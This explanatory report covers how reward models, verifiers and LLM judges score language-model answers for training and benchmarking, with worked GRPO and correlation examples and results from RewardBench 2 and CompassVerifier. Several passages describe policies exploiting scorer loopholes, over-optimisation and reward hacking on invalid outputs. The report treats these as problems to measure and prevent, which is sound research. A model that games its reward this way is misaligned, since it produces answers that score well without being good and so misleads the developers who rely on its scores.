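# Reward models and evaluation benchmarks in the training and measurement of language models

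## What do a reward model and a benchmark have in common?

A reward model is a trained model that reads a prompt and a language model's answer and outputs a score for how good the answer is. Developers use the score in training to push the language model towards higher-scoring answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to measure what a model can do and to compare models. Both score the quality of generated text, as Gehrmann (2025) points out in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*. Yet researchers in the two fields mostly work apart. In Gehrmann's count of citations from 2021 to 2025, fewer than a tenth of the papers that one field cited came from the other. The fields also often have different names for the same method.

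Both tools apply to a language model after pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into imitation of example answers, tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, something scores them, and the model's weights are updated to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is usually called the *policy*, written π. For a prompt x, it is a probability distribution over possible answers y, so two samples from the same prompt can differ.

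### The things that do the scoring

In this report, a *scorer* is anything that maps a prompt x and an answer y to a number s(x, y). The simplest kind is a *verifier*, a program that checks the answer against a reference, a test or a rule. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt is to find the sum of the primes below 20. The verifier uses a pattern match to extract the final number from the answer, then returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a coding task, the verifier runs the submitted function against unit tests.

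No such check exists for an explanation of opportunity cost. A reward model can still score one because it has learned to score answers from data, usually choices that people or other models made between pairs of answers. An *LLM judge*, which needs no special training, is a language model prompted to score or compare answers, often with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with points attached. Evaluation researchers also have older *metrics*, such as word overlap with a reference text. The output of any of these scorers becomes the *reward* when a developer uses reinforcement learning to raise it.

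Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI. In their account, a task is a prompt plus a *grader*, which scores that one task. An *environment* combines tasks and graders with the actions the model can take and the software in which those actions take effect. It might be a clone of Airbnb in which the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. (Some people also call a single task in its container an "environment".) The same package can be used for training or benchmarking, though an employee of one startup estimated that requests for training were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for developers, describes the same scoring components, with outputs from 0 to 1, for both evaluation and fine-tuning. The company is now retiring it.

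### One expected score

Let D be the distribution that prompts come from. Both uses concern the same quantity:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,s(x,y)\,]$$

In words: draw a prompt, let the policy answer it, score the answer, and average over very many repetitions. Nobody can compute this exactly, so developers estimate it from n prompts with k sampled answers each:

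$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s(x_i, y_{ij})$$

A benchmark score estimates the expected score of a fixed policy's outputs. Training changes the policy to increase the same expectation. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026), a paper on more efficient fine-tuning, writes its objective in this form, as a maximum over the model's weights θ.

The gradient of J with respect to the weights θ is the expectation of s(x, y) ∇ log π<sub>θ</sub>(y|x). Each sampled answer therefore contributes the gradient of its own log-probability, multiplied by its score. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes six training methods in this form. They differ in where the answers come from, what scores them, and how the algorithm turns a score into the multiplier. The formula doesn't include the derivative of s, so the scorer can be a neural network, a regular expression or a person, which is why a benchmark's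 scoring rule can be used as a reward.

The estimate is noisy in either use. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population, so every score has a standard error. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, notes that a two-point gap between two models on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. It reanalysed one public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

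### How a reward model learns its scores

People find it hard to put a number on an answer and easier to say which of two they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into numbers. It assumes that each item i has a hidden strength p<sub>i</sub> > 0 and that a judge prefers i to j with probability p<sub>i</sub> / (p<sub>i</sub> + p<sub>j</sub>). Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same textbook, then sets p = e<sup>r</sup>, so that r can be any real number. For a prompt x with a chosen answer y<sub>c</sub> and a rejected answer y<sub>r</sub>, dividing top and bottom by the first exponential gives

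$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function r is the reward model. In practice it is a language model with a small extra layer that reads the internal state at the last token and outputs one number. Training fits it by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimising, over all the labelled pairs,

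$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Training therefore mostly corrects pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, and a reward model's scale has no natural zero. This hardly matters in training, but it does when someone reports the score as a result. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the mean reward-model output on 200 prompts kept out of training as one of its evaluation measures. It compares the raw values only within a single configuration, and uses one shared reward model to compare different language models. Unlike an accuracy of 60%, a mean reward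 of 1.7 is meaningful only in comparison with another score from the same reward model.

### Putting a score to work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these pieces in sequence. Developers collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, then sample answers from the policy and update it so that its answers score higher on the reward model. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, Lambert reports 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

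*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented post-training recipe, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. Lambert, who worked on the recipe, recalls that the team first planned to say "ground truth rewards". "Verifiable" is broader and suits code better, since many different programs can pass the same tests.

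Either method usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *DéjàQ* (2026), which applies RLVR to problems that the system itself evolves, writes the full objective for a prompt as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,s(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model, and the KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's own answers, of log π<sub>θ</sub>(y|x) − log π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x). It is large when the new policy favours answers that were improbable under the starting model. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence. Developers use the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. A benchmark score has no such term, so a model can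 score 80% however far it has moved from its starting model.

Best-of-N improves a model's answers without training the model. The model generates N answers to a prompt, a scorer ranks them, and the user gets the top one. This is easy to set up but takes a lot of compute to run, because the model has to generate N answers to every prompt. Rejection sampling begins the same way, then fine-tunes the model on the top-ranked answers.

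### Eight answers to one maths problem

Suppose the policy answers one maths problem eight times and a verifier grades three answers 1 for correct and five 0 for incorrect. The mean grade, 37.5%, measures the policy's accuracy on that problem, and a benchmark would average it with the means for its other problems.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, takes the same eight grades and asks how each answer did relative to its siblings. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

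$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \mathrm{mean}(s_1,\dots,s_8)}{\mathrm{std}(s_1,\dots,s_8)}$$

The mean is 0.375, and the standard deviation of a set of 0s and 1s with that mean is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. A correct answer therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77. Some code divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation, which gives +1.21 and −0.72. Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage, and the update makes the tokens of the three correct answers more probable and those of the five wrong answers less probable. The eight answers' advantages sum to zero, since 3 × 1.29 and 5 × 0.77 are both about 3.87.

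*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses this right-or-wrong version of the formula. The advantages then depend only on the share of correct answers, so they are easy to tabulate.

| Correct out of 8 | Measured score | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 12.5% | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 37.5% | +1.29 | −0.77 |
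| 4 | 50% | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 87.5% | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 100% | 0 | – |

The top and bottom rows are good measurements but provide no training signal. Barber and Denain's interviewees consider this when buying tasks. Several wanted the model to pass a task at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The second row shows that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the grades on problems where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. Lambert reports a proposal to leave out the division, which would give +0.625 and −0.375 in the worked example. The objection is that a lone success on a hard problem may be the most useful result in the batch.

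If the same policy is right 37.5% of the time and its answers are independent, at least one of eight is correct with probability 1 − 0.625<sup>8</sup>, or about 98%, so best-of-8 with a perfect scorer would succeed that often. For training with the drift penalty, Lambert derives the policy that maximises the objective. Its probability for an answer is proportional to π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x) · e<sup>s(x,y)/β</sup>. With β = 0.5, the odds of a correct answer go up by a factor of e², which raises the probability from 37.5% to 82%.

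### Where the two uses part

Training queries the scorer far more often than benchmarking does. The *DeepSeekMath* run drew 64 answers per question from a pool of around 144,000 questions, so one pass through the pool would take about 9.2 million grades, compared with a few thousand for a typical benchmark run. That favours small, fast scorers in training. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), a study of rubric-based rewards, an 8-billion-parameter judge supplied the rewards and a separate 32-billion-parameter judge graded the finished policies. The stated reason for using two judges was to avoid grading a policy with the model that had rewarded it, but their sizes also fit the difference in volume.

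The policy also adapts to a training scorer. It stays fixed during a test, but in training it shifts after every batch towards whatever earned reward, and the updated policy produces the next batch. The scorer therefore has to score accurately kinds of answers that nobody had seen when it was built. Even a sound verifier has limits, because the policy can adapt to the particular tasks. *LegoEnv* (2026) describes training a 27-billion-parameter model on 1,516 generated environments, with the verifiers that had screened those environments as the reward. The evaluation pass rate rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% by step 40 and stayed in that range (the gains were too small to be statistically significant), while the training reward kept rising. By then, a higher expected score on the training tasks no longer implied a higher expected score on other tasks.

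Benchmarking and training are also sensitive to different errors. If a judge adds 0.2 to every answer's score, the benchmark result is 0.2 too high, and comparing it with a result from a stricter judge is misleading. The same error does not affect training with GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean and so leaves the advantages unchanged. Training suffers more from a judge that gives good and bad answers the same score. *CogEvol* (2026), which uses one scorer as both the reward and the benchmark for generated learning pages, had this problem with its earlier judge prompts, which gave 91% of a baseline model's pages the top mark for scientific correctness. Rewritten prompts cut that to 3% and spread the marks out. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on designing algorithms, uses a continuous score instead of pass or fail for a similar reason, since most submissions fall short of the baseline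 and a binary reward would treat them all alike.

The two uses differ most on rare errors. A loophole that appears in one answer in ten thousand moves a benchmark average by at most 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. In training with GRPO, if that answer is the only one of 64 sampled answers to earn the reward, its advantage is about +7.9, and the update makes the model more likely to produce it again.

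During training, an optimiser acts on a reward model's score immediately, without reading the answers. A benchmark result goes to a person, who can read the transcripts, find that a formatting bug lowered the score by ten points, and discard the result. But people optimise too. Lambert describes how AI companies "hillclimb", improving a model step by step on a chosen set of benchmarks, so a benchmark can be part of a slower training loop in which staff make the changes. Both loops are subject to Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart and holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control.

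## Can a reward model serve as an evaluation?

Researchers used evaluation metrics as rewards before anyone had built a reward model for text. In the mid-2010s, developers trained translation and summarisation systems to predict the next word of human-written texts, then measured the finished systems with BLEU or ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. Reinforcement learning let them train on the metric itself. Gehrmann traces this work from machine translation in 2016 through image and video captioning to summarisation in 2018. A text can share many words with its reference and still be unreadable, and the trained systems drifted towards disfluent text that scored well. To counter this, researchers mixed the next-word objective back in or wrote extra rewards by hand. Metrics that compare meaning instead of wording later reduced the problem considerably.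 One learned metric, BLEURT, appeared in 2020. Researchers checked it as a measurement in that year's shared test of translation metrics, and by 2021 they were experimenting with it as a reward.

Preference-trained reward models came instead from work on games and robotics in 2017 and were applied to summarisation in 2020. Gehrmann notes that the 2020 summarisation team checked how ROUGE correlated with its human preferences, but used neither the newer meaning-based metrics nor the existing collections of human judgements.

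The two literatures have rarely cited each other since. Gehrmann examined up to 300 papers per field per year and sorted the papers they cited by words in the titles and abstracts ("metric" for metrics papers; "reward", "reinforcement" or "policy" for reward-model papers). Under 10% of citations were between the two fields. Reward-model papers gave almost 40% of their citations to their own field, and metrics papers gave 15 to 20%. Sorting by keyword is crude, but the pattern held in every year from 2021 to 2025.

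### What each field missed

Gehrmann also ran two small experiments to see whether the separation does any harm. The first used *M-RewardBench* (2024), a multilingual test of reward models. In part of it, a model must pick which of two translations human raters scored higher, so random guessing would get 50%. On the hard pairs, where the human scores are close, Gehrmann tried CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters that the benchmark's own comparison had left out. CometKiwi beat GPT-4o on translations from English, with 68% against 61% into German and 86% against 80% into Chinese. It did much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English, with 59% against 71% from German and 59% against 77% from Chinese.

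The second experiment did the reverse, testing prompted language models on a benchmark for metrics. SEAHORSE contains over 100,000 human judgements of summaries, including whether the source article supports what a summary states. A metric trained on SEAHORSE data had a correlation of 0.59 with the human labels, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for the language models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those two models agreed with each other 89% of the time, while two human raters agreed 73% of the time. This suggests that the models respond to the same features of a summary, and that these differ somewhat from the features people use. The trained metric had an advantage because it was trained on labels from the same raters, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are now old. Gehrmann concludes only that it remains unclear whether judges have caught up with dedicated metrics on this task.

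Both experiments concern narrow tasks that metrics researchers have worked on for years, so they don't show that a general reward model would improve by borrowing from metrics. They do support Gehrmann's practical advice to test new scorers on both fields' benchmarks and to share methods for handling ties, checking calibration and collecting test data.

Gehrmann stops short of merging the fields, for two reasons. First, a metric should have a narrow, public definition so that a score means the same thing in two organisations, whereas a reward model has to cover everything its developer cares about, including when to refuse a request. A reward model therefore encodes one company's policy, and two companies' models can disagree without either being wrong. Second, Goodhart's law applies if everyone trains and measures with the same few scorers, because models would learn any flaw in the scorers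 and the results would not reveal it.

### Measuring with a reward model

The simplest measurement is the policy's average reward-model score on a fixed set of prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a way of training on preferences without a separate reward model. The paper used this average in one experiment, where the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The average was trustworthy there because the sentiment classifier that did the scoring had also generated the preferences, so it was the true reward.

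The paper's summarisation and dialogue experiments had no true reward, so it reported a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge, GPT-4, preferred the policy's answer to a fixed baseline answer. A reward model can replace the judge by scoring both answers, and the win rate is then the share of prompts on which the policy's answer scores higher.

Average reward and win rate can disagree. Suppose policy A scores 5 points higher than policy B on one of ten prompts and 0.3 points lower on each of the other nine. A's average reward is 0.23 points higher, but its win rate is 10%. Which result matters depends on whether the 5-point gap arose because A avoided a disastrous answer or because of a quirk in the reward model, and someone has to read the answers to find out.

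Developers can also use the score to choose among *checkpoints*, the copies of a policy saved during training. They run each checkpoint on the same held-out prompts and keep the one with the highest average score or win rate. This needs no human labels, so they can do it every few hundred steps.

### Each prompt has its own zero

Adding 10 to every score leaves a Bradley-Terry reward model's preferences unchanged. The freedom goes further than that, because the added amount can differ from prompt to prompt. Let f be any function of the prompt alone, and define r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). For two answers to the same prompt,

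$$\sigma\big(r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2)\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) + f(x) - r(x,y_2) - f(x)\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function f could add 100 points to every answer whose prompt mentions cats, and the reward model would fit the preference data equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, states, "Only differences of rewards are supervised." Training with the drift penalty would not reveal f either. The optimal policy weights each answer by e<sup>r(x,y)/β</sup>, so f multiplies the weight of every answer to a prompt by the same e<sup>f(x)/β</sup>. This factor cancels when the probabilities are normalized to sum to one. The DPO paper states both results as lemmas.

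For measurement, the consequence depends on which prompts the two averages cover. If policies A and B answer the same prompts, f adds the same amount to both averages:

$$J'(\pi_A) - J'(\pi_B) = J(\pi_A) + \mathbb{E}_x[f(x)] - J(\pi_B) - \mathbb{E}_x[f(x)] = J(\pi_A) - J(\pi_B)$$

If the two policies answer different prompts, the two expectations of f differ and do not cancel. A policy that averages 2.1 on coding prompts and 0.4 on medical ones may be no better at coding. Likewise, the average may rise from one month's user traffic to the next because people asked different things.

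One remedy is to score a reference answer to each prompt and report the policy's score minus the reference's, which removes f. Some earlier RLHF work normalised rewards this way with human-written answers, though to stabilise training. Another remedy is to have annotators also compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to another. The difference f(x₁) − f(x₂) then no longer cancels, so the labels begin to constrain it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that nothing in the theory restricts comparisons to answers to the same prompt. The paper recommends cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so annotators make fewer mistakes. However, annotators then have to judge answers to unrelated tasks against each other, such as a good poem and a fair tax calculation.

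The DPO method exploits the free function. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy π gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where Z(x) is the sum that normalises the probabilities. The last term depends only on the prompt, so dropping it changes no preference, and what remains is a score that anyone with both models can compute. Every policy trained with DPO is therefore also a reward model, and *M-RewardBench* tests several of these "implicit" reward models alongside the ordinary kind. A score of zero from one of them has a definite meaning, but not a useful one for evaluation: the trained policy is exactly as likely to produce the answer as the starting model was.

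### A correlation of 0.96 and the wrong answer twice

Researchers usually check a scorer by correlating its scores with human ratings. For example, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' open-ended answers are, correlates reward-model scores with average human ratings. A correlation that pools answers to many prompts can be high even if the scorer can't tell good answers from bad ones to the same prompt at all.

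Suppose two prompts have two answers each, with true qualities of 9 and 8 on the first prompt and 2 and 1 on the second. A scorer gives them 8 and 9, then 1 and 2. Both lists have a mean of 5, and the deviations from it are 4, 3, −3 and −4 for the true qualities and 3, 4, −4 and −3 for the scores. The products of paired deviations sum to 48 and each list's squared deviations sum to 50, so the correlation is 48/50 = 0.96, even though the worse answer gets the higher score on both prompts. If each prompt's own mean is subtracted first, the correlation becomes −1. The high correlation comes entirely from the first prompt's answers scoring higher than the second's, which doesn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same prompt.

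*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how much this matters with real judges. The main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate answers, three from versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring answer was selected, with ties broken at random. The study treated the dataset's stored quality scores as the truth, though they too are only a proxy for it.

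The pooled correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but the correlation within prompts was 0.27. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice. Landesberg's main measure is *recovery*, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge's choices achieve, and it was 21%. (In the four-number example above, random choice averages 5, perfect choice 5.5 and the scorer's choices 4.5, so recovery is −100%.) Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so the pooled correlation mostly reflected agreement about prompts.

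Much of the loss came from ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores, and two answers to the same prompt got identical scores in two thirds of comparisons. When Landesberg showed the judge two answers side by side and asked which was better, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61% on the same 7,000 pairs. Some of those pairs were easy by design, which inflates both recovery figures. In a stricter test with four candidates, comparing every pair did worse than scoring answers one at a time. Side-by-side comparison is worth trying, but a team has to test it on the kind of choice it intends to use the judge for.

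Landesberg repeated the scoring with five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The pooled correlation is higher than the within-prompt one for every judge, as Landesberg stresses. But it also ranks the five judges in the correct order of recovery, while the within-prompt correlation swaps the second and third. Five judges are too few to settle this, but the pooled figure looks usable for choosing between judges on one dataset and misleading as a measure of how good the chosen judge is. It also depends heavily on the candidate answers. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, GPT-5's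 pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although its ability to separate the other four answers had not changed.

Landesberg trained no models, so the link to reinforcement learning is an inference. The inference is strong for GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and so removes any part of the score that depends only on the prompt. GRPO also samples all its answers from one policy, and these are likely to resemble each other more than answers from different models do. A pilot with several answers from a single model gave a pooled correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 2.2%, but it used only 24 prompts.

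*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests the same situation on a larger scale. The team collected eight answers from a single model to each of 842 instructions, had people check every answer against every constraint in the instruction, and asked judges to rank the answers. They scored the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is roughly the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Human raters reached 0.755, which corresponds to about 88% of pairs in the right order. Gemini-3-Pro reached 0.609, or about 80%, and none of the dedicated reward models exceeded 0.2, or 60%. This may be because general preference data contains few pairs that differ only in whether an answer obeyed a constraint such as a word limit. The judges also did worse when the answers were better, which is a problem for using a fixed scorer on a series of improving models.

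### Calibration

A scorer is calibrated if its numbers match observed frequencies. In a Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores predicts how often people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. If the gap is 2 points, they should prefer it about 88% of the time, since σ(2) ≈ 0.88, and a developer can check this on held-out comparisons. A single score doesn't correspond to any frequency, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to small, fast models, recommends adding a calibration layer wherever a system needs a probability, for instance to decide whether to pass a question to a larger model. The layer learns from labelled answers how often those with a given score are correct. It can't fully correct for differences between prompts, because a score of 2 may go with a good answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another, and a curve fitted to all prompts averages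 over the two.

Calibration also does little to help choose between answers. Landesberg fitted rising curves from judge scores to reference scores, which raised the pooled correlation by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points. A rising curve keeps the scores in the same order, so the top answer doesn't change. Adding answer length to the calibration raised recovery by 2.6 points by breaking ties. But it also reduced by 3.7 points the judges' agreement with the reference on which of two answers was better, so the tie-breaks were not tracking quality.

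Reward models tend to have the opposite fault to GPT-5's ties. Their outputs are continuous, so two equally good answers almost never get the same score, and an optimiser will favour the higher-scoring one. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) found this oversensitivity in four leading reward models, using prompts from the benchmark RewardBench 2 that have several equally good answers. Grouping close scores gave all four a better balance between ignoring meaningless differences and detecting real ones. The paper rescales the scores within each prompt before measuring anything, which also removes f.

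### Ranking models and ranking answers

Translation researchers have long tested their metrics in two ways. *System-level* agreement measures how closely a metric's ranking of whole translation systems matches people's ranking, and *segment-level* agreement measures the same for individual translations. A metric can do well on one and poorly on the other. Gehrmann suggests that reward-model benchmarks should report more segment-level results, including calibration, because training uses the difference between two answers' scores.

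A scorer that is weak on single answers can still rank models well, because its errors average out over many prompts. Suppose model A gives the better answer on all 1,000 prompts, and a judge picks the better answer 55% of the time with independent errors. A wins about 550 comparisons, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the ranking is almost certain to be right. The margin shrinks quickly when the models are closer in quality. If A is better on only 60% of prompts, its expected share of wins is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 51%, and distinguishing that from 50% takes around 10,000 prompts.

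Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove errors that all favor the same model. If A wrote the answers worth 9 and 2 in the four-number example and B wrote those worth 8 and 1, the scorer prefers B on both prompts, and adding similar prompts would only make this wrong result look more certain. Something similar seems to happen in matters of taste. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, compared rankings by language-model judges with those of human panels and typically found rank correlations of 0.35 or less. Changing the judge often changed the order of the models. The paper advises against using such judges to rank models at all, which is sensible for advertising copy but probably too strict for tasks on which people agree more.

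### Scorers built for both uses

Some teams now design a scorer from the start for both training and evaluation. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained general-purpose judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For each pair of answers in the training data, a larger model wrote several critiques, each covering what the user wanted and the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before naming a winner. The team used a verifiable reward that checked only whether the one-word verdict matched the known label. They kept the critiques that passed and trained the judge on those, with an extra loss term on the verdict itself.

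Their own benchmark for judges, JudgerBenchV2, combines both kinds of agreement. A judge compares ten models' answers with GPT-4o-mini's and earns points for each verdict that matches the reference verdict. It loses points if its ranking of the ten models or their win counts differ from the reference. The two measures can favor different judges. CompassJudger-1-32B, an older judge, matched 81% of individual verdicts and RISE-Judge-32B only 74%, but RISE-Judge-32B's ranking of the models was slightly closer to the reference. The reference was the majority view of three language models, two of which were also among the judges tested, so their scores should be given less weight.

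The evidence that CompassJudger-2 helps to improve models is indirect. In the test, other models used its critiques to revise their answers, with no change to their weights. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the chat benchmark ArenaHard rose from 47.9 to 51.2 with CompassJudger-2's critiques, but fell to 45.1 with critiques from a 7-billion-parameter RISE judge.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, did run the training. Their verifier takes a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "invalid". It has to handle cases where pattern matching fails. For example, √8 matches a reference answer of 2√2 if any form of the value is acceptable, but not if the simplest form is required. The "invalid" label covers truncated or endlessly repeating answers as well as broken questions. In a benchmark, this label keeps faulty questions from counting against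 the model. Liu and colleagues argue that the label matters in training too, because invalid outputs are especially prone to reward hacking.

One study tested verifiers on VerifierBench, a set of answers with human-checked labels, and then used several of those verifiers as the reward when training the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO. AIME and MATH500 are sets of competition mathematics problems.

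| Source of the reward | Accuracy on VerifierBench | AIME 2024 after training | MATH500 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 2.7 | 34.1 |
| Math-Verify (rules) | – | 8.9 | 63.1 |
| Tencent-RLVR, 7B | 78.5 | 17.4 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted | 63.8 | 19.6 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 73.3 | 19.8 | 81.2 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5 | 21.2 | 82.2 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8 | 21.2 | 83.3 |

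The most accurate verifiers also produced the best policies, as they should if the same scorer is to serve for both evaluation and training. This ranking did not hold among the less accurate verifiers. Qwen2.5-32B was the least accurate of the five models, yet the policy trained on its verdicts finished within two points of the best on both tests. This is probably because of how Liu and colleagues built VerifierBench. They discarded answers on which small models agreed, and took the test cases largely from those on which a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, still gave conflicting verdicts under different prompts. Most answers in a training run are easier to check, so a verifier that fails on the disputed cases can still supply a good reward. The large drop in policy performance came from training with Math-Verify, a rule-based tool that checks whether two formulas are equivalent. Such tools often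 fail to match a correct answer written in an unexpected form, and each failure in training penalises a correct solution.

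## How are reward models tested, and do the tests predict training results?

The direct way to test a reward model is to train a policy on it and see whether the policy improves. That is slow and expensive, so developers usually run a cheaper test first. They collect prompts that each have one good answer and one or more worse ones, and count how often the reward model gives the good answer the highest score. The resulting share is its *ranking accuracy*. For a set S of examples, each with a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and rejected answers y₁⁻ to y<sub>K</sub>⁻,

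$$\mathrm{Acc}(r) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S} \mathbb{1}\Big[\,r(x,y^+) > \max_{k}\, r(x,y_k^-)\Big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Only answers to the same prompt meet in the formula, so the arbitrary amount that a reward model can add for each prompt cancels. The size of the gap plays no part either. A win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 10.

RewardBench (2024), the first widely used benchmark of this kind, has 2,985 prompts on chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning, each with two answers. Many of its prompts came from tests that developers also run on finished language models. Good reward models soon scored above 90%.

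### Building RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) wanted the successor, *RewardBench 2*, to use prompts that no other test had used. If a reward-model test shares prompts with the tests of the trained policy, that overlap may explain a correlation between their scores. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked a chatbot. The team also compared its prompts with twenty common evaluations to rule out overlap. Each prompt outside the Ties domain has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% when there are only two answers.

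| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right | How the team checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | Programs, then by hand |
| Maths | 183 | Correct result | Majority vote of models, then by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that it should decline | Rubrics and GPT-4o, then by hand |
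| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked, not a slightly altered one | Checked the method, not each item |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | By hand |

The four answers to each precise-instruction prompt come from the same model. If they came from different models, a well-written answer that breaks the constraint might be compared with a clumsy one that obeys it, and it isn't obvious which should score higher. Across the whole benchmark, the answers come from 20 models, because Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt.

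Ties covers questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. If a reward model gives red 3.0, green 2.4 and brown 1.9, both correct answers score higher than the wrong one, so the model earns the accuracy part of the score. The other part requires the gap between correct and incorrect answers to be larger than the spread among the correct ones. The gap between green and brown is 0.5 and the spread between red and green is 0.6, so the model fails this part. A policy trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from green to red than by switching from brown to green.

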